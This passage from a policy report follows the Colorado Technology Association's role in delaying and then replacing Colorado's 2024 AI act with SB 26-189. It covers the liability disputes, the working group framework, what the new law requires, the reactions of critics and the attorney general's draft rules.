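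Congress was meanwhile considering a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which could have made the Colorado debate moot. Polis supported the ban, according to Tech Policy Press's *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power*. Morris Saunders's statement to Richard did not mention it, and neither she nor the association is known to have taken a public position on it. Their complaint that Colorado was alone could reflect a preference for national rules, which is different from supporting a ban on state rules. The Senate removed the ban from the bill in July.

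### The August special session

Polis called legislators back on August 21, mainly to fill a budget gap, and put the AI law on the agenda. Rodriguez and Titone introduced SB25B-004, usually called SB 4, which would have replaced the law with a shorter one based more on disclosure. Industry backed a rival House bill.

This time Morris Saunders testified in favour of amending the bill, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-004* (2025). Consumer, labour and disability groups supported the bill. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, opposed it, so the association no longer took one of the industry's toughest positions.

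The main dispute was over joint and several liability. Under this rule, a claimant can recover the full amount from any one of the responsible parties, who must then try to recover the others' shares. If the delivery company had customised its ranking software in a way that made it biased, the software vendor might have had to pay for the harm.

Rodriguez wanted the joint liability rule because a deployer accused of discrimination may not know everything about the system it bought. Rachel Beck of the Colorado Chamber Foundation objected that developers can't control how buyers customise their products, according to The Sum & Substance's *Liability provision is newest obstacle for reform of artificial-intelligence regulations*. Both concerns were valid. Joint liability protects people who can't tell which company caused the harm, but it can make a careful developer pay for harm caused by a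 careless buyer.

Rodriguez thought he had a deal on the night of Sunday, August 24, but it had collapsed by Monday morning. Alamosa Citizen (2025) reported that it would have simplified disclosures, let consumers correct information about themselves and changed how developers and deployers shared liability. Rodriguez told the Senate that business, labour, educators and consumer advocates had come together but that "big tech" disliked the liability.

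That account leaves out some of the opposition. *Tech group lauds move to delay new AI regulation* (Colorado Politics, 2025) reports that the Colorado Chamber, which was negotiating for small businesses and hospitals as well as technology companies, told its members early on Monday to ask senators to vote no. In the *Colorado Chamber Statement on AI Legislation* (Colorado Chamber of Commerce, 2025), Loren Furman said that the chamber and the association had worked "in good faith" for a compromise. She also repeated the "only state" argument, this time against the liability system. It is unclear what the association itself said about the Sunday deal.

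Rodriguez then reduced SB 4 to a delay until June 30, 2026. Titone took her name off it in protest. The House passed it 48–14 and the Senate 29–3, and Polis signed it on August 28.

Morris Saunders thanked Rodriguez for the delay in a statement to Colorado Politics. She said it was an opportunity to work on "practical solutions that strengthen consumer trust, safeguard jobs, and preserve Colorado's competitiveness", and promised that the association would be an active partner. The new date was six months earlier than she had wanted in May, but unlike with the April date she had rejected, legislators would have the full 2026 session to change the law before companies had to comply. The association and the Colorado Chamber defended the pause again in September, in Colorado Politics' *From pause to possibility* (2025).

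## September 2025 to late 2026: helping to shape a replacement law

The September 2025 article in Colorado Politics presented the views of both the association and the Colorado Chamber. Morris Saunders and Furman, the two groups' chief executives, presumably wrote it, since in March 2026 they referred to it as something "we wrote".

They argued that the pause let lawmakers, businesses and consumer advocates build on existing progress "rather than starting over" and bring more people into the discussion. They also warned that rushed or badly designed rules discourage investment and leave "responsible employers exposed". These arguments were a useful answer to Titone, who suspected the industry wanted the law to disappear.

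In 2026, legislators started over in one sense by repealing the act's text and writing a new one. But the new law still uses the idea of a consequential decision and gives individuals several of the same rights, so the September promise was mostly kept.

In their March 2026 follow-up, Morris Saunders and Furman wrote that state leaders had done exactly what the two had asked, including bringing "more voices to the table". The claim about more voices is debatable, because the group that wrote the replacement law was small and met in private.

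### The working group's framework

Polis convened the working group at the Colorado Chamber's recommendation, according to News From The States. Its members included Morris Saunders, Furman, Anaya Robinson of the ACLU of Colorado, Marissa Molina of the Community Economic Defense Project, and Adam Burrows, a Denver venture capitalist.

The group published its framework in March 2026. According to Coltrain and Klamann's *Colorado inches closer to new AI regulations*, it covered technology that processes personal information to produce predictions, rankings or other information that guides a decision about someone. It applied to consequential decisions in education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services. It excluded ordinary tools such as calculators and spell-checkers, and consumer chatbots such as ChatGPT.

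The August 2025 deal had failed over liability, which the framework left the courts to divide between developers and deployers according to the facts of each case. If the Denver delivery company's ranking software discriminated against older applicants, a court would decide how much the vendor and the company were each at fault. This was fairer to a careful vendor than joint liability, but neither business could know its share in advance.

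The group's vote was unanimous, but nearly every member also voted for "targeted revisions", so the vote showed only that nobody wanted to block the framework. Burrows was one of the few who voted for the framework as it stood. Members had postponed the vote several times, partly because they disagreed about whether to exempt hospitals and insurers.

The vote was still valuable because the two sides now had a shared draft that members said they would try to defend together. In 2025 they had gone to the legislature without one.

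Morris Saunders said the association had voted yes with changes in mind. She looked forward to seeing "this progress reflected in the forthcoming legislation". Neither she nor the association appears to have said publicly which changes it wanted.

### From opposition to support

Rodriguez introduced SB 26-189 on May 1, 2026, less than two weeks before the session ended. The bill followed the framework closely. One difference was a time limit on the right to cure, according to TSS Colorado's *Rodriguez introduces new AI bill, drawing kudos from business and consumer groups* (2026).

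On May 5, Morris Saunders testified in support of the bill before the Senate Business, Labor and Technology Committee. Exactly a year earlier, she had told the same committee that the association opposed SB 25-318. Annette Quintana also testified in support on the association's behalf, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026), which does not record what either of them said.

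The association was now more supportive of the bill than some of its allies were. Furman, who had helped negotiate the framework, testified for the Colorado Chamber in favor of amending it. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group, said the bill's "broad definitions and new liability regime" would make it harder to develop and adopt AI in Colorado. Nobody testified against the bill, and the committee approved it 5–0.

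The association had good reasons to support a bill it had helped to write. The 2024 act was due to take effect on June 30 if legislators failed again.

The House passed the bill 57–6 on May 9. The Senate approved the final version 34–1 on May 12, and Polis signed it two days later. In a statement to The Colorado Sun, Morris Saunders called the bill "a compromise, shaped by intentional stakeholder engagement" and said it was more workable for start-ups, small businesses and employers. The association's board chair, Kim Brown Wilmsen, called it "more workable than 205", according to TSS Colorado's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing*.

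Others in the industry were less enthusiastic. Liz Peetz of Comcast, which has a representative on the association's board, helped negotiate the bill. Peetz said more businesses could now say, "This is slightly better than 205."

### What the new law requires

SB 26-189 takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies to decisions made from that date. It drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programmes, the impact assessments and the annual checks for discrimination. Companies no longer have to report discrimination to the attorney general or publish summaries of their systems. The law also removes the general rule that chatbots must identify themselves as AI.

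The law regulates "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, its output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The delivery company's software qualifies because it determines which 20 of the 300 applications the recruiter reads.

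The vendor must give the company a description of the software's intended uses, known limitations and the kinds of data used to train it. The vendor must also explain how to use and monitor the software, and tell the company about important updates. Both businesses must keep records for three years.

The delivery company can notify applicants with a prominent link on its application page. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language and explain the person's rights. If the software misread an applicant's employment dates, the applicant can ask how to correct them and request a human review.

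The law requires the reviewer to have training, the authority to change the decision, and access to the relevant evidence, and not to simply default to the software's answer. But the company only has to offer a review "to the extent commercially reasonable". If most of the 299 rejected applicants asked for one, the company could argue that it can't reasonably review them all. This limit largely addresses the association's 2024 complaint about the burden of appeals, but it makes applicants for jobs that attract many people less likely to get a review.

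Morris Saunders's claim that the new law is more workable for start-ups is right, even though the law has no small-business exemption. The 2024 act's exemption for small deployers mostly covered assessments and programmes that the new law doesn't require of anyone, so they lose little. Small developers, which the 2024 act didn't exempt, have much lighter documentation duties than before.

The law eases requirements for some industries. Health care providers in Colorado are exempt from most of it except when they make employment decisions, though they must give patients a general notice. The law also excludes fraud prevention from consequential decisions, which should settle the bankers' complaint about blocked card payments.

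### Who pays for discrimination

The new law confirms that a developer or a deployer can be liable under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws when its software influences a decision. Courts must allocate fault between them. The law does not create new joint and several liability, which Rodriguez had wanted in August 2025.

A developer is liable only if the deployer used the software in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. If the delivery company used its hiring software to choose whom to lay off, and the vendor had never offered it for that purpose, the company would be responsible for any resulting discrimination.

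The law also generally bars a vendor from using a contract to make its customer pay for the vendor's own discrimination. This protects small deployers, which often have to accept a large vendor's standard terms.

### The December 2024 proposals and the 2026 law

The table compares the new law with the proposals that Champoux presented for the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. It also includes two exemptions from the groups' longer draft.

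| December 2024 proposal | Outcome | What the 2026 law does |
|---|---|---|
| Tie algorithmic discrimination to existing law | Adopted in effect | Drops the term and relies on existing state anti-discrimination laws |
| Narrow "consequential decision" | Partly adopted | Excludes routine scheduling and drops legal services, but covers all homes, not only primary residences |
| Narrow "high-risk AI system" | Partly adopted | Exempts tools that only organise information, but covers rankings and scores that influence a decision |
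| Clarify "substantial factor" | Partly adopted | Replaces it with "materially influence", which the attorney general can clarify |
| Replace appeals with reports to the attorney general | Not adopted | Keeps human review by the deployer, where commercially reasonable |
| Add a 90-day right to cure | Partly adopted | Gives 60 days, with exceptions, until 2030 |
| Require reasonable cause before the attorney general demands documents | Adopted in effect | Drops the special power to demand them and leaves general consumer protection powers |
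| End self-reporting of discrimination | Adopted | Contains no such duty |
| Revisit small-business exceptions | Not adopted | Has no exemption based on size, but imposes fewer duties on everyone |
| Limit developers' disclosures to intended or contracted uses | Adopted | Covers only uses for which the developer sold, marketed or configured the system |
| Start in 2027 | Adopted | Starts on January 1, 2027 |
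| Limit the attorney general's rule-making | Not adopted | Requires rules on disclosures and human review, and allows others |
| Narrow "intentional and substantial modification" | Partly adopted | Looks at whether the system's use changed, not at new risks of discrimination |
| Reduce documentation | Adopted | Shortens developers' list and ends impact assessments |
| Protect all confidential or proprietary information | Not adopted | Protects trade secrets and information that other laws protect |
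| Accept recognised risk management frameworks | No longer relevant | Requires no risk management programme |
| Narrow the duty of care | Went further | Has no duty of care |
| Exempt lenders under federal credit law | Partly adopted | Lets them rely on federal notices that meet its requirements |
| Exempt AI used only for scientific research | Largely adopted | Exempts developers that use a system only for research and not in a consequential decision |

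The business groups got most of what they asked for, and more than they asked for on the duty of care. Their main defeat was on appeals, and they also failed to get the exemption for "preparatory" tasks.

The table doesn't show how much of this the association brought about. Polis and Weiser had also wanted a lighter law, and consumer groups on the working group accepted the framework. The right to cure was a compromise, because the attorney general must offer it only where a cure seems possible and can withhold it from companies that break the law knowingly or repeatedly.

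### What the critics say

Representative Javier Mabrey voted for the bill but said it did "nowhere near enough". He described the systems used to choose who gets a job or a home as "black boxes" that even their developers sometimes don't understand. He wanted individuals to be able to sue under the law, and promised to bring the issue back to the legislature.

The complaint about explanations is a good one because the new law, unlike the 2024 act, doesn't explicitly require a company to give the main reasons for a decision. A company might try to comply by saying that software ranked the applications and the applicant did not make the shortlist, which would not help the applicant work out whether the ranking was wrong. The applicant can ask what kinds of personal data the system used and where the data came from, but isn't told automatically.

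The new law "puts it more on the individual", as one person told the Miami Herald. This matters most for discrimination, because a single applicant can rarely detect it and the 2024 act would have required the company to look for it.

Rodriguez had wanted developers to test for discrimination. He now expects the risk of liability to make them test anyway. That may work for large vendors with a lot to lose, but the incentive is weak if victims rarely find out that they have a case.

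The Colorado AFL-CIO objected to the loss of the discrimination analyses and asked sponsors to remove the right to cure. Its executive director, Dennis Dougherty, told a House committee that the bill might be "the best we can do right now" but should not be a model for other states. The People's Alliance for Responsible Technology, a coalition of labour and consumer groups, was more positive and called the bill "a good first step".

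### The attorney general's rules

Duball's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency* reports that after the bill passed, Morris Saunders promised that the association would "remain engaged" so that the law and its rules were clear and practical. David Stauss, a privacy lawyer, told Duball that the rules on "materially influence" would significantly affect the law's scope. If the attorney general reads the phrase broadly, many more companies will have to send notices and offer reviews.

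The attorney general published interim draft rules on October 6, 2026, for SB 26-189 and a separate law on chatbots. The drafts kept the January 1 start date. In a cover letter, the attorney general's department said it would focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that such a statement doesn't bind the attorney general and gives companies nothing concrete to plan around. It wanted the rules to apply no earlier than 12 months after publication. Failing that, it asked for a grace period or staged deadlines. It also asked the department to estimate the cost of compliance and to narrow a presumption about when software materially influences a decision.

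Crenshaw is right that the letter isn't binding. But the right to cure already gives many companies 60 days to fix a first mistake, which makes a further year's delay harder to justify. The stronger argument for delay is that the attorney general has until January 1 to adopt the required rules, so companies may see the final version only shortly before they have to follow it.

At the public hearing on October 26, technology, banking and other business groups complained about the short timetable and possible conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Consumer advocates asked for stronger rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) testified at the hearing and submitted written comments with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group.

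It is unclear whether the Colorado Technology Association filed its own comments or supported another delay. Neither Morris Saunders nor the association appears to have taken a public position on federal pre-emption of state AI laws or on the lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI filed against the 2024 act.
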